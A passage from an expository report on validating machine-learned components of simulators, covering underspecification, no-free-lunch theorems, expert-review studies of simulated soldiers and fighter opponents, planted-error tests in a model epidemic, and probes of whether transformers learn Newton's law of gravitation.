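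More precise measurements of gentle swings could tell these two functions apart, but they can't rule out every wrong function. Adding (|x| − 0.5)³ to sin x wherever |x| exceeds 0.5 gives a smooth curve that agrees exactly with sin x throughout the training domain and differs from it by about 91 at x = 5. A physicist can reject both alternatives to sin x without new data, because a full turn brings the pendulum back to the same position and the force must therefore repeat. Conceptual model validation supplies this kind of argument.

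The problem is harder for simulators, because they compute how a system changes over time and feed each result into the next step. Some systems can settle into more than one long-term pattern, like a ball that can come to rest in either of two hollows. The starting points that lead to the same pattern form a basin. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a result about models that learn such behavior from recordings. If the data leave out some basins and the learning method assumes nothing about the system's equations, infinitely many models reproduce the observed basins perfectly and still have a substantial error elsewhere.

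They also trained three common types of model, 50 times each, on four recordings from one basin of a two-basin system. The models matched the training data but failed in the other basin. More data from the first basin didn't help, while data from both basins quickly did. The models could represent the whole system, but when the team took networks that already reproduced both basins and retrained them on only one, their error in the other rose about 20-fold.

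A method with stronger assumptions did much better. It builds an equation from a list of candidate terms, such as x and x³, that the developer supplies. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, a single recording usually determines the behavior in every basin. When they left out the cubic term that the system needed, this method failed too. The list is a written assumption that a reviewer can dispute before training. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) traced earlier failures to a mismatch between the models' structural assumptions and typical properties of physical systems. With better assumptions, the paper's models predicted accurately in regimes absent from the training data. So learned models can extrapolate, but they need suitable assumptions in addition to data.

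### No free lunch

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems, published in the 1990s, are a related result about learning algorithms in general. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrated them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which gives eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. Of the four possible outcomes for that pair, any algorithm's predictions will be right about both kinds in one, about only one kind in two, and about neither in the last. If all four outcomes are equally likely, every algorithm does no better on average than a coin toss.

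This reasoning extends to testing on held-out data. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compared a scientist who picks the model with the best held-out score to one who picks the worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well on cases outside the data. Wolpert concluded that an algorithm succeeds when it suits the problems it is used on, and that trusting held-out tests requires an assumption about those problems that nobody has formalized. He did not claim that all problems are equally likely or recommend picking the worst model.

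Sterkenburg and Grünwald concluded, more constructively, that theory can guarantee that many standard algorithms will do well relative to a class of permitted models. The algorithm takes this class as an input alongside the data, and the class expresses the developer's assumptions. For the radar network, such a guarantee could at best show that training finds a good network of the chosen type for data like the logs. A conceptual model would show whether that type of network suits radar detection, which the guarantee does not cover.

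In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argued that the theorems matter little in practice. Most possible datasets are random noise, but real data have regularities, and neural networks tend to prefer simple patterns. Even networks designed for images learned successfully from tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks. This is a good answer to the claim that the theorems make machine learning hopeless, but it is less helpful for extrapolation, which Goldblum and colleagues treated as a separate problem. A preference for simplicity can also favor the wrong model. The polynomial is arguably as simple as the sine, and Göring and colleagues found that the networks they examined started out biased toward systems with only one resting state.

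### Same training, different behavior

Underdetermination matters more because training often doesn't produce the same function every time, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training process underspecified when it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Arbitrary choices then determine which model the developer gets.

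The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1. Yet the first epidemic peaks with about 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with about 1.5 percent. In the example plotted in the paper, two sets of parameters fitted the observed cases identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

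Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on distorted ones. Ten medical networks for detecting eye disease also diverged more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. This closely resembles the case of a simulator component that encounters a new radar.

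The same description would fit all 50 classifiers, and the permissive reading of the defense rules would accept it. A developer can use such variation as an inexpensive check by training many copies of the radar network and seeing where they disagree. Disagreement at 0.01 square meters would show that the logs don't determine the answer there. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the copies can share a fault.

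Later work widened the concept. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) treats the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, as a hidden assumption about which function to prefer. *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026) extends the study of equally accurate models from single predictions to chaotic systems, where small differences grow over time.

The work most relevant to simulation concerns interventions, in which someone changes part of a system and observes the result. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a lower limit on error for any method that learns only by observation. Suppose two models fit all the observations but disagree on 40 percent of possible interventions. Any model the method returns must disagree with at least one of them on at least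 20 percent of interventions, and that one could be the true model. More observations of the same kind can't lower that figure if they never include the cases that would distinguish the two models.

In one experiment by Khanzadeh and colleagues, networks learned from 60,000 images of colored digits in which ink color correlated with digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out images, but when the team edited a single digit, they disagreed with labels based on its shape 26 percent of the time. The team also devised a remedy that lists candidate causal models and chooses interventions to rule them out until the remaining models agree. If the true model is on the list, the remaining models' predictions are guaranteed to be correct within the range of interventions considered. If it is not, the guarantee can fail without warning. Nobody can run such interventions on an enemy's radar,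 although the developer of an emulator could run them on the original code.

These results show that a model can have accurate outputs and the wrong structure. Researchers can study how often this happens, and whether tests can detect it, in experiments where they know the true structure, such as Barlas's simulation experiments and work with a network trained on planetary orbits.

### The case for judging by prediction alone

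Some uses require only predictions. If a training exercise requires plausible detection ranges for transports and bombers over land, and the network supplies them, it hardly matters whether the network computes a fourth root. Barlas, who prioritized structure, also defined validity as usefulness for a purpose. The logic of held-out testing may be incomplete, but Wolpert regarded such testing as a formal version of the scientific method, in which scientists judge competing theories by how well they predict new experiments.

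Better data can also reduce the disagreement between models. Göring's networks failed with data from one basin and succeeded with data from two, and logs of small targets would rule out many bad curves for the radar network. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, reduced disagreement among equally accurate models by correcting outlying data, fixing local biases and reconciling pairs of models, and kept accuracy competitive. But making models agree does not make them right, and the bias correction needs validation data near the case in question. The data must vary across the conditions that matter for the intended use, and such data are missing for a stealth aircraft or a future war.

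People tune hand-built models too, which is the most awkward objection for defenders of conceptual models. Modelers can't observe the friction beneath a glacier directly, so they infer it from the measured speed of the ice, and the inferred friction may compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. The epidemic example is worse still, because its forecast could be wildly wrong even though its equations were exactly right, so a sound conceptual model is not enough to ensure an accurate forecast.

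People can, however, use explicit structure to see what else to measure. D is how long a person stays infectious, so doctors can estimate it from patients, and surveys of social contact help to estimate β. D'Amour and colleagues noted that real epidemic models rely on this kind of outside evidence. A weight in a neural network usually doesn't correspond to anything that could be measured separately. This difference is a better argument for explicit structure than the claim that hand-built models don't depend on data.

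### Training data in place of equations

Jakeman and colleagues adapt verification and validation for learned models because these models depend on data. Of their 16 recommendations for scientific machine learning, four concern defining the problem, two verification and three validation. The other seven cover continuing work such as documenting data, testing software and comparing the model with alternatives. In their account, validating a conventional model means testing whether its governing equations can reproduce the important properties of the real system, and for a learned model the training data take the place of the equations.

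This is a fair description of where a learned model gets its content. Whether the data can replace the equations depends on which of the four functions of conceptual model validation is being considered.

Reviewing the data can reveal some wrong assumptions before training starts. Jakeman and colleagues ask developers to document the biases and limitations of their data, which can expose gaps such as the missing logs from over water. But the reviewer cannot yet detect a wrong relationship between cross-section and range, because the network has not learned one.

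Data can serve as a standard for verification only at the points they contain, so Jakeman and colleagues recommend practice problems with known answers. A developer could generate detection ranges from the fourth-root law, train a network on them and check whether it recovers the law. This might expose a programming error or an unstable training procedure, but it would not show what the same kind of network learned from real logs. Testers of conventional code can often also check whether errors shrink at the rate theory predicts as the calculation becomes finer, but no such rate is known for most neural networks.

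Data are most useful for setting limits on a model's use, provided that someone has kept a proper record of them. Jakeman and colleagues want developers to specify separately the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and final application. In their glacier example, the validation data cover changes over the past decade, while the application is a forecast for 2100. As with the radar logs, the record shows where the evidence stops but not how the model will fail beyond that point.

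The substitution fails at the fourth function, which is to justify using the model where no real data exist. Ten thousand log entries record only past detections, so any claim about a new kind of target needs other evidence. Jakeman and colleagues write that validation can only partly assess errors in a model's structure, and that significant research is still needed before anyone can reliably estimate those errors in purely learned models. They report more progress with hybrids that keep trusted physical equations. Their final recommendation is to explain how a model makes its predictions so that experts can compare the explanation with scientific understanding. This comes closest to giving a reviewer an equation to judge, though they concede that researchers have no universal definition of interpretability.

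## Studies of expert reviewers

Even if a learned model could explain its predictions, experts would still have to judge the explanations. Conceptual model validation relies on the same kind of judgment, and a substitute for it only has to match how well reviewers do in practice, which is far from perfect. There is little evidence on how well they do, and it is fairly old. One small study tested how well people find the assumptions in a written model. Other researchers tested people who watched a simulation run and rated its behavior, which is often the only way to review a learned component.

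### The assumptions behind a falling ball

Spiegel, Reynolds and Brogan (2005), in *A Case Study of Model Context for Simulation Composability and Reusability*, ran a contest with a small prize for nine students and faculty members. Each contestant received a short written model of a ball falling through a fluid and had two weeks to list every situation in which reusing the model might give invalid results. Spiegel and his co-authors call the conditions that rule out such situations validation constraints, such as the ball's mass staying constant as it falls. Contestants ignored programming questions, such as which numerical method to use, so the task was close to a pure review of a conceptual model.

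The model looks simple. Gravity pulls the ball down at a constant 9.8 meters per second squared, while buoyancy and drag oppose the fall. The main drag force is

F = ½ ρ v² (πd²/4) c

where ρ is the density of the fluid, v the ball's speed and d its diameter. The drag coefficient c depends on the Reynolds number, vd/ν, where ν is the fluid's kinematic viscosity (roughly, its resistance to flowing). The description states some assumptions openly. The ball is perfectly smooth, the fluid has the same density everywhere, and one kind of drag is negligible below the speed of sound.

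The organizers merged the entries into a master list of 29 constraints. The best three contestants had found 21, 19 and 16 of them (72, 66 and 55 percent). Each contestant missed several that others had listed. Spiegel and colleagues had also noticed that different teams tended to produce different lists, because each team left out what its members all took for granted. They don't claim that the master list is complete, so the true percentages may be lower.

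Some of the constraints are exotic, such as those excluding balls so extreme that the uncertainty principle or general relativity would matter. Contestants scored the same for thinking of relativity as for thinking of something ordinary, so the totals don't show whether reviewers would catch the constraint that matters for a particular use.

An ordinary constraint can matter a great deal. A golf ball is about 4.3 cm across, so at 30 meters per second in air its Reynolds number is roughly 86,000. Flow around a smooth ball becomes turbulent at a Reynolds number of about 400,000, which reduces drag, but dimples lower that threshold to about 40,000. The model would treat the golf ball as smooth and overestimate its drag. A cannonball fired at 800 meters per second breaks several constraints. It moves sideways as well as down, exceeds the speed of sound, and climbs into thinner air. Gunners in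 the First World War found that they could increase their range by firing above the angle they had believed was best, because the shell met less resistance at altitude, an effect that a model with uniform air density can't reproduce.

Spiegel and colleagues also sorted the constraints by what a user has to do about them. A fixed property such as smoothness needs only one check, before the run. A limit on speed needs checking throughout the run, because a ball that starts below the speed of sound may later exceed it. Constraints on how the ball interacts with other objects become important when a user connects the model to a larger simulation, as defense modelers often do.

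Pooling reviewers' findings should help. If the top three contestants had missed constraints independently, all three would have missed only about one of the 29 (0.28 × 0.34 × 0.45 × 29 ≈ 1.2). Some constraints are harder to think of than others, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones, and the actual number was probably higher. *Iterative and Incremental Validation of Simulation Conceptual Models* (Çilden, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) reports from experience with Turkish defense projects that tacit assumptions come out gradually, over several rounds of negotiation among developers, users and sponsors. A radar model, for example, needs people who understand radar, people who know what the user wants and people who know what the computers can do. The paper offers no measurements, but the contest suggests why one round with one reviewer is not enough.

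### Officers rating simulated soldiers

Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues (2002), in *Validation of Human Behavior Representations*, reported that few developers of human behavior models built anything resembling a conceptual model, and that most checks of the models' results relied on expert opinion. Goerger, in *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations*, found that the most common method was face validation, in which experts watch the model act and judge whether its behavior looks right. Those running the validations often chose experts partly for their availability and did not routinely train them for the task.

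Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, tested how well expert review works with 182 US Army infantry officers who had experience of urban warfare. The officers watched simulated soldiers carry out two attacks and one defense in a model of a training village at Fort Benning, Georgia. They saw the action on a two-dimensional map and answered 159 questions adapted from the Army's own checklists for evaluating infantry units. The questions ranged from small subtasks to overall verdicts.

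The researchers told some officers that the display showed real soldiers and others that it showed a simulation. They also gave each officer a seven-point scale, a five-point scale or a choice of "go" or "no-go". The six resulting groups all watched the same behavior.

The groups' mean scores for the soldiers' individual skills ranged from 0.48, in a group using the five-point scale, to 0.92, in a group using go/no-go. These scores are on a common scale from 0 to 1, where anything below 0.5 was a fail and anything above about 0.67 a pass. The rating scales themselves explain part of the gap, because an officer who finds a performance barely acceptable scores it 1 on a go/no-go scale and somewhere in the middle on a five-point one. But an accrediting official who saw only the final number could have rejected or accepted the model depending on which form the officers had filled in.

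Officers also disagreed with one another. Goerger and colleagues judged the spread of answers inconsistent for 50 of the 159 questions, or 31 percent. They then looked for four patterns that they classed as bias:

| Pattern | What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bias | Gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions | 23 (13%) |
| Anchoring bias | Formed a view early and gave the same verdict on over 90% of later questions | 30 (16%) |
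| Confirmation bias | Gave overall verdicts out of line with the scores for the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast bias | Became markedly harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

Ninety-seven officers (53 percent) showed at least one pattern. When the researchers excluded these officers, the mean score for individual skills rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and the remaining officers' answers were closer to the researchers' answer key.

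These labels are debatable. An officer who thinks one fatal mistake outweighs ten good decisions will give an overall verdict that doesn't match the ratings of the parts, and may be right. Goerger and colleagues partly concede this by recommending that experts be allowed to give more weight to the items they consider important. The officer who answered only 16 of the 159 questions complained that the display didn't show enough to judge, which is arguably a sound response to a two-dimensional map. Discarding half of the experts is also a drastic way to get agreement. The effect of the scale and the disagreement over 50 questions are more reliable findings, since neither depends on how the researchers defined bias.

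The share of officers who showed bias did not differ significantly between those who believed they were watching real soldiers and those who did not. Goerger and colleagues concluded that the Army's checklists work as well for simulated soldiers as for real ones. They recommended describing in words what each score means, training experts with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and using software to warn experts when their overall verdict doesn't match their earlier answers.

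Even if experts agreed, they could be wrong. Harmon and colleagues called it a myth that experts will recognize invalid behavior when they see it. They reported that experts had often described a simulated person's quirk as distinctly "human" when a programming error had caused it. This is anecdotal but plausible. People hesitate and make odd choices, so an observer can find a human reason for almost anything a simulated soldier does.

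Campbell and Bolton (2005), in *Validating Human Behavior Representations*, described how to collect such opinions more carefully. Every expert should follow the same procedure, and some should have had no part in building the model. The experts should record their judgments separately before anyone combines them, so that the review does not become what military modelers call a BOGSAT, a "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Even then, Campbell and Bolton considered expert judgment alone insufficient to validate a model of human behavior.

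### Rating machine-generated fighter pilots

Researchers at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre have applied this kind of structured rating to opponents produced by machine learning. Fighter pilots in training simulators often fly against computer-controlled aircraft whose rules professionals write by hand. In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) investigated whether an algorithm could generate such opponents and whether instructors would find them as good as the handwritten ones.

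Toubman began with four hand-written models, each controlling a team of four enemy aircraft. Each was a finite-state machine, which divides behavior into states, such as attacking or defending, and specifies when to switch between them. Toubman split these models into their states and transitions, removed duplicates and added variants with altered values. For example, a rule that turned an aircraft 90 degrees one way had a variant that turned it 90 degrees the other way. An algorithm called dynamic scripting then chose among the rules. It gave each rule a weight and adjusted the weights over 40 simulated fights against one enemy formation and 40 against another, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The final model used the highest-weighted version of each rule.

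The algorithm originally produced simple lists of rules. In earlier pretests, an aircraft using these rules would flip back and forth between attacking and defending when it was attacking one opponent while under attack from another. Toubman thought this behavior might be effective in automated fights but judged it too unlike a human pilot's for training. The cause appeared to be an unforeseen interaction between rules when the opponents made small movements, so Toubman changed the algorithm to build finite-state machines instead.

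Sixteen active Dutch F-16 pilots and one former pilot then flew in teams of four against the four hand-written and four machine-generated models, without knowing which was which. Five weapons instructor pilots from another air base watched recordings of the fights and filled in a questionnaire, the Assessment Tool for Air Combat CGFs (ATACC), which former instructor pilots had helped to develop. CGFs, or computer-generated forces, are the simulated aircraft. The questionnaire's nine items, each with a five-point scale, cover how far the enemy challenged the pilots, reacted to them and flew realistically. For instance, the assessors rated how often the enemy forced the pilots to change their tactical plan and how often it behaved intelligently.

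A pilot study showed that rating all 33 recordings would take too long, so each assessor received ten, drawn from a pool of 16. The instructors in the pilot study also said that they couldn't judge how intelligent the enemy was without knowing how experienced its human opponents were, so Toubman gave the assessors that information.

An ordinary statistical test would have been little use for comparing the two sets of ratings because, as Barlas pointed out, failing to find a difference is only weak evidence that none exists. Toubman therefore used two one-sided tests, a method that starts by assuming that the average ratings differ by at least some margin δ. One test tries to rule out a difference of δ or more in one direction, and the other does the same in the opposite direction. If both succeed, the method declares the two sets equivalent, which means that

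−δ < (mean for machine-generated models − mean for hand-written models) < δ.

Six of the nine items passed, including realistic flight, intelligence and the overall test of the pilots' skills. The machine-generated enemies differed significantly on two items. They more often came close enough to matter and more often reacted to the zone where the pilots' missiles could reach them. The ninth item, whether the pilots could fire without being threatened, was inconclusive. Toubman concluded that the evidence established neither complete validity nor invalidity, and called the models valid "to a moderate extent".

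That seems a fair description, and the method gives further reasons for caution. No earlier study offered a basis for the margin δ, so Toubman calculated it from the spread and number of the ratings. Noisy ratings and small samples therefore widen the margin, and it does not reflect how large a difference would matter to a trainee. The two significant differences are not necessarily faults. An enemy that takes a missile's range into account more often may be the better opponent, but the procedure counts any difference from the hand-written models against the new ones.

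The machine-generated models also closely resembled the hand-written ones. They shared the same starting formations and mostly used the same rules with different numbers. The equivalence found on six of nine items is therefore weaker evidence for a neural network that learned to fly from scratch. Van Oijen and Toubman (2021), in *Are We Machine Learning Yet?*, checked the websites of nine software packages for simulated forces and found no mention of machine learning, which may help explain why ratings of machine-learned opponents were scarce.

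### What ratings reveal about assumptions

Ratings can expose an assumption when it affects visible behavior. An instructor pilot doesn't need to know how the model works to notice that a simulated aircraft turns more sharply than its airframe allows, or ignores a missile that a real pilot would see. For a training simulator, this may be most of what is needed, since trainees also see only the behavior. Campbell and Bolton cited some evidence that a model can improve trainees' performance without reproducing how people think.

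But ratings of behavior can reveal only so much because, as Campbell and Bolton also noted, many different implementations can produce the same behavior. Suppose one simulated pilot turns for home when fuel falls below a third, and another turns for home after 20 minutes. If every recorded fight starts with full tanks and fuel falls to a third in about 20 minutes, both pilots leave at about the same time, and experts will give them the same score. If an analyst then adds an external fuel tank to study longer missions, the second pilot will go home with plenty of fuel left. A reviewer who had read the 20-minute rule in a document would have objected. Experts who only watch would discover the problem only if somebody thought to change the fuel load, as in the tests under altered conditions that system dynamics modelers recommend.

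Ratings also depend on the experts' assumptions about the enemy. The Dutch assessors compared simulated opponents with what they expected of an enemy, and the statistical baseline was a set of models that other professionals had written. If all of them held the same mistaken view of an enemy air force's tactics, a model that reproduced those mistaken tactics would score well. The same risk exists when experts review a written model, as the contest teams showed by leaving out what they all took for granted. But an outsider, such as an intelligence analyst, can later find the mistaken tactic in the document and object to it.

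Experts can often evaluate a neural network only by watching the behavior it produces. Goerger wrote in 2003 that it was very difficult to perform more than a face evaluation of even the simplest behavior model built as a neural network. Interpretability methods have improved greatly since then, but they don't help a reviewer who only watches the simulated aircraft.

### Review with and without a written model

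With a written model, an expert can object to a specific assumption, such as uniform air density, and a reviewer who misses it does no lasting harm if a colleague finds it later. When experts can only watch behavior, the comparable objection is that the enemy seems too passive, and 182 trained officers may spread their scores for that over the whole scale. The developer can change the reward or the training data, but the experts then have to watch and rate the new version from the beginning.

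If the nine contestants had received a neural network trained on recorded falls instead of the written model, they could still have listed thin air, dimples and supersonic speed as things that might matter, from their knowledge of physics. As with the radar logs, they could have learned from a description of the recordings which of those conditions the data covered, but not how the network behaves in the others. Experts reviewing a learned component can therefore identify which conditions to ask about, but finding out how the component behaves in them requires tests or some way of interpreting the network.

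Reading a model isn't sufficient by itself. Toubman could not accurately predict from inspection whether the hand-written and machine-generated models would behave comparably, even though both consisted of readable rules. In the case of the flip-flopping aircraft, each rule was reasonable and the fault appeared only when the rules ran together. Observation revealed the fault, and the readable rules then helped Toubman explain it and choose a remedy. The fault would have been just as easy to observe with a neural network, but much harder to explain.

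None of these researchers gave the same experts the same model with and without its documentation, so the value of the documentation remains unmeasured. The contest offers the closest thing to a benchmark for a substitute for that documentation. Its best entrants found 55 to 72 percent of the known constraints in a model far simpler than any military simulator. Professional reviewers working in teams might do better on a model of that size and worse on a military simulator. A data record or interpretability method that exposed two thirds of a learned component's important assumptions would fall well short of an ideal review, but it might do about as well as a capable person working alone.

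## Experiments in which the true structure is known

Experts who can only watch a component's behavior won't find a hidden fault unless someone changes the right condition. To learn how well such changes expose faults, researchers need a system whose workings they know. They can then plant an error in a model of it, or train a network on its outputs, and see whether a test reveals the fault.

### An epidemic with planted errors

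Barlas (1989), in *Tests of Model Behavior that Can Detect Structural Flaws*, wrote a simulation of an imaginary epidemic and treated it as the real world. Susceptible people catch the disease, become contagious, then visibly contagious, recover with temporary immunity, and finally become susceptible again. The rate of new infections is

infection rate = i × f × S × C

where S is the number of susceptible people, C the number of contagious people, f the fraction of possible contacts that take place, and i the infections per contact. This cycle makes the disease flare up about every 32 months. Births add a rising trend, and everyone except the visibly contagious can have children.

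Barlas then built three faulty models of this world, assuming that the modeler could observe only the number of visibly contagious people:

- The immigration model leaves out births and the way a growing population produces more of them. A steady inflow of about 23 people a month replaces them.
- The permanent-immunity model assumes that nobody catches the disease twice, which breaks the cycle. Barlas raised population growth and tuned the other parameters until enough new susceptible people arrived to make the disease flare up anyway.
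- The simplified model contains many small errors that modelers commonly make. It drops or merges several delays, folds deaths into a net growth rate, replaces the infection formula with a lookup table, and doesn't distinguish visibly contagious people from other contagious people.

All three passed the standard output comparisons. The immigration model matched the epidemic about as closely as a second run of the epidemic with different random noise did.

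Barlas next applied three structure-oriented behavior tests, which Jay Forrester and Peter Senge had suggested in 1980. An extreme-condition test sets a parameter to an extreme value and compares the result with what the real system would do. A behavior sensitivity test identifies the parameters that strongly affect the model and checks whether the real system would be equally sensitive to them. A modified-behavior prediction test is possible when people know how an altered version of the real system behaves. The tester makes the same alteration to the model and checks whether the model behaves the same way.

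| Model | Extreme condition: nobody recovers | Sensitivity | Modified behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Failed: long, mild cycles on a rising trend | Passed | Small error: with permanent immunity, outbreaks came at constant intervals |
| Permanent immunity | Failed: flare-ups continued on a rising trend | Failed: halving fertility stretched the cycle from 35 to 60 months | Failed: without population growth, the disease rose and fell once |
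| Simplified | Failed: persistent growth | Failed: immunity lasting 50% longer produced huge, growing cycles | Passed, with minor problems |

When nobody recovers, visible cases in the epidemic itself rise sharply and then decline steadily. The visibly contagious soon make up most of the population, and because they have no children, births no longer keep up with deaths. In the immigration model, newcomers arrive at the same rate no matter how many people are sick.

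Halving fertility in the epidemic only flattens the rising trend. The permanent-immunity model reacted much more strongly because its flare-ups depended on a supply of new people, so the test also identified the part that Barlas had tuned too heavily. The immigration model passed its sensitivity test because its cycle of infection was intact. It also had no fertility rate to vary, because Barlas had left out the part that contained it. A model can therefore pass a sensitivity test partly because it lacks the parameter that would expose the error.

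The extreme-condition test detected faults in all three models, but we can't infer from this how often it would detect faults in general. Barlas used one invented system, planted the errors, chose the tests and judged the resulting curves by their general shape.

These tests can detect a fault without a written account of the model, but they also require a referent, which here means knowledge of how the real system would respond. Barlas could run the epidemic with recovery switched off. Nobody can do that to a real population, and Barlas wrote that an analyst would instead have to anticipate the response from expert opinion, theory and published data. A tester who didn't know that visibly sick people had no children would have had no reason to expect the decline, and might have approved the immigration model.

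Finding the cause of a fault takes more than detecting it. Barlas traced the immigration model's failure to its formula for births, which he could read. In *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation*, Barlas and Korhan (2000) called structure-oriented behavior tests indirect, as opposed to direct checks of a model's equations. Only the indirect tests are available for a neural network unless interpretability methods can supply a readable description of its structure.

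### A network trained on orbits

In 2025, Vafa, Chang and colleagues published *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, in which the known structure was Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. The network received only past positions, at intervals of a week or six months, so it could learn about speeds and masses only from those positions.

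The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Compared with a baseline that assumed the planets stayed where they were, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could apply Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between a planet and its star is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning that they continued its training on a small set of new examples. Given the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

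In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which makes gravity depend on the planet's mass and nothing else. Only two of the five included distance at all.

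The task was feasible. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to the predictions of a simple method, which received the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. But the strange formulas are probably what the search returned when no simple law fitted the network's answers, rather than laws that the network uses.

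### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it uses when the data fit more than one answer. The probe checks whether those assumptions match a theory the tester specifies.

The theory must define the state, meaning everything about the present that affects the future. In the simplest example, the lattice, a marker starts at position 1 on a short line and can move left, move right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" lead to the same state because both leave the marker at position 2. The tester gives each state a random label, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences, and looks at the labels the copy assigns to new sequences. Vafa and colleagues repeated this with 100 sets of labels.

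Let φ(x) be the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x; D) the network's answer for x after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe produces two scores, averaged over the datasets:

R-IB = share of pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′) for which m(x; D) = m(x′; D)

D-IB = 1 − share of pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) for which m(x; D) = m(x′; D)

R-IB measures whether the network treats sequences with the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes sequences with different states. Both are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would score perfectly on R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

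They also ran the probe on Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The networks had learned from lists of moves, and the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. The table includes an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a fixed-size memory from step to step, whereas a transformer can refer back to the whole sequence.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
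|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

The lattice scores are for a line with five positions. Both trained networks almost always predicted legal moves in both settings, but neither came close to perfect scores on Othello. The transformer also did worse than the LSTM on the lattice, and all the networks' scores there fell as the line grew longer.

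For orbits, where the state is a set of continuous numbers, the labels were simple linear functions of the state. The researchers checked whether the network gave similar answers for two orbits whenever it should have under the theory. It often did not, and it sometimes gave similar answers for orbits with very different states.

One explanation is that the networks track only the information needed for the next prediction. Two different Othello boards can allow the same set of legal moves, and the trained transformer was worse at distinguishing such boards (a D-IB of 0.458) than boards with different legal moves (0.625). A simulator component could have the same weakness. A network trained to predict a pilot's next turn might not distinguish a pilot who is low on fuel from one who is out of missiles, if both turn for home. The difference would matter if an analyst added a tanker aircraft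 to the scenario.

These scores depend on how many examples are used to fine-tune the network. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer on 10 examples instead of 100, its R-IB was 0.862 and its D-IB was 0.363. With 500 examples, its R-IB was 0.578 and its D-IB was 0.853. The probe is therefore better for comparing networks under one procedure than for setting a pass mark. It can also understate what training achieved. On Othello, the trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one, but after fine-tuning it could tell which color had more discs with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for the untrained network.

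### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected that fine-tuning changes the network's weights and can erase the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained weights. They then tested whether the network's internal values already encoded the force, using a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those values fitted to a known quantity.

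On 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A similar probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network had added useful information. Full fine-tuning reduced the correlation to 0.05 and weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide what a network has learned, but weaker evidence that the network had learned Newton's law. The linear probe's average error was still 24.5 percent. The best formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contained 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine function, and its inverse-square term included neither of the two masses that Newton's law requires. They also criticized the fine-tuning data because every star had the same mass. That criticism is fair for the test on our solar system, but Vafa and colleagues let the stars'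 masses vary tenfold when they searched for formulas.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, where the original networks predicted badly, the linear probe's estimates of energy were off by 140 percent on average. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 percent by supplying what the original network lacked.

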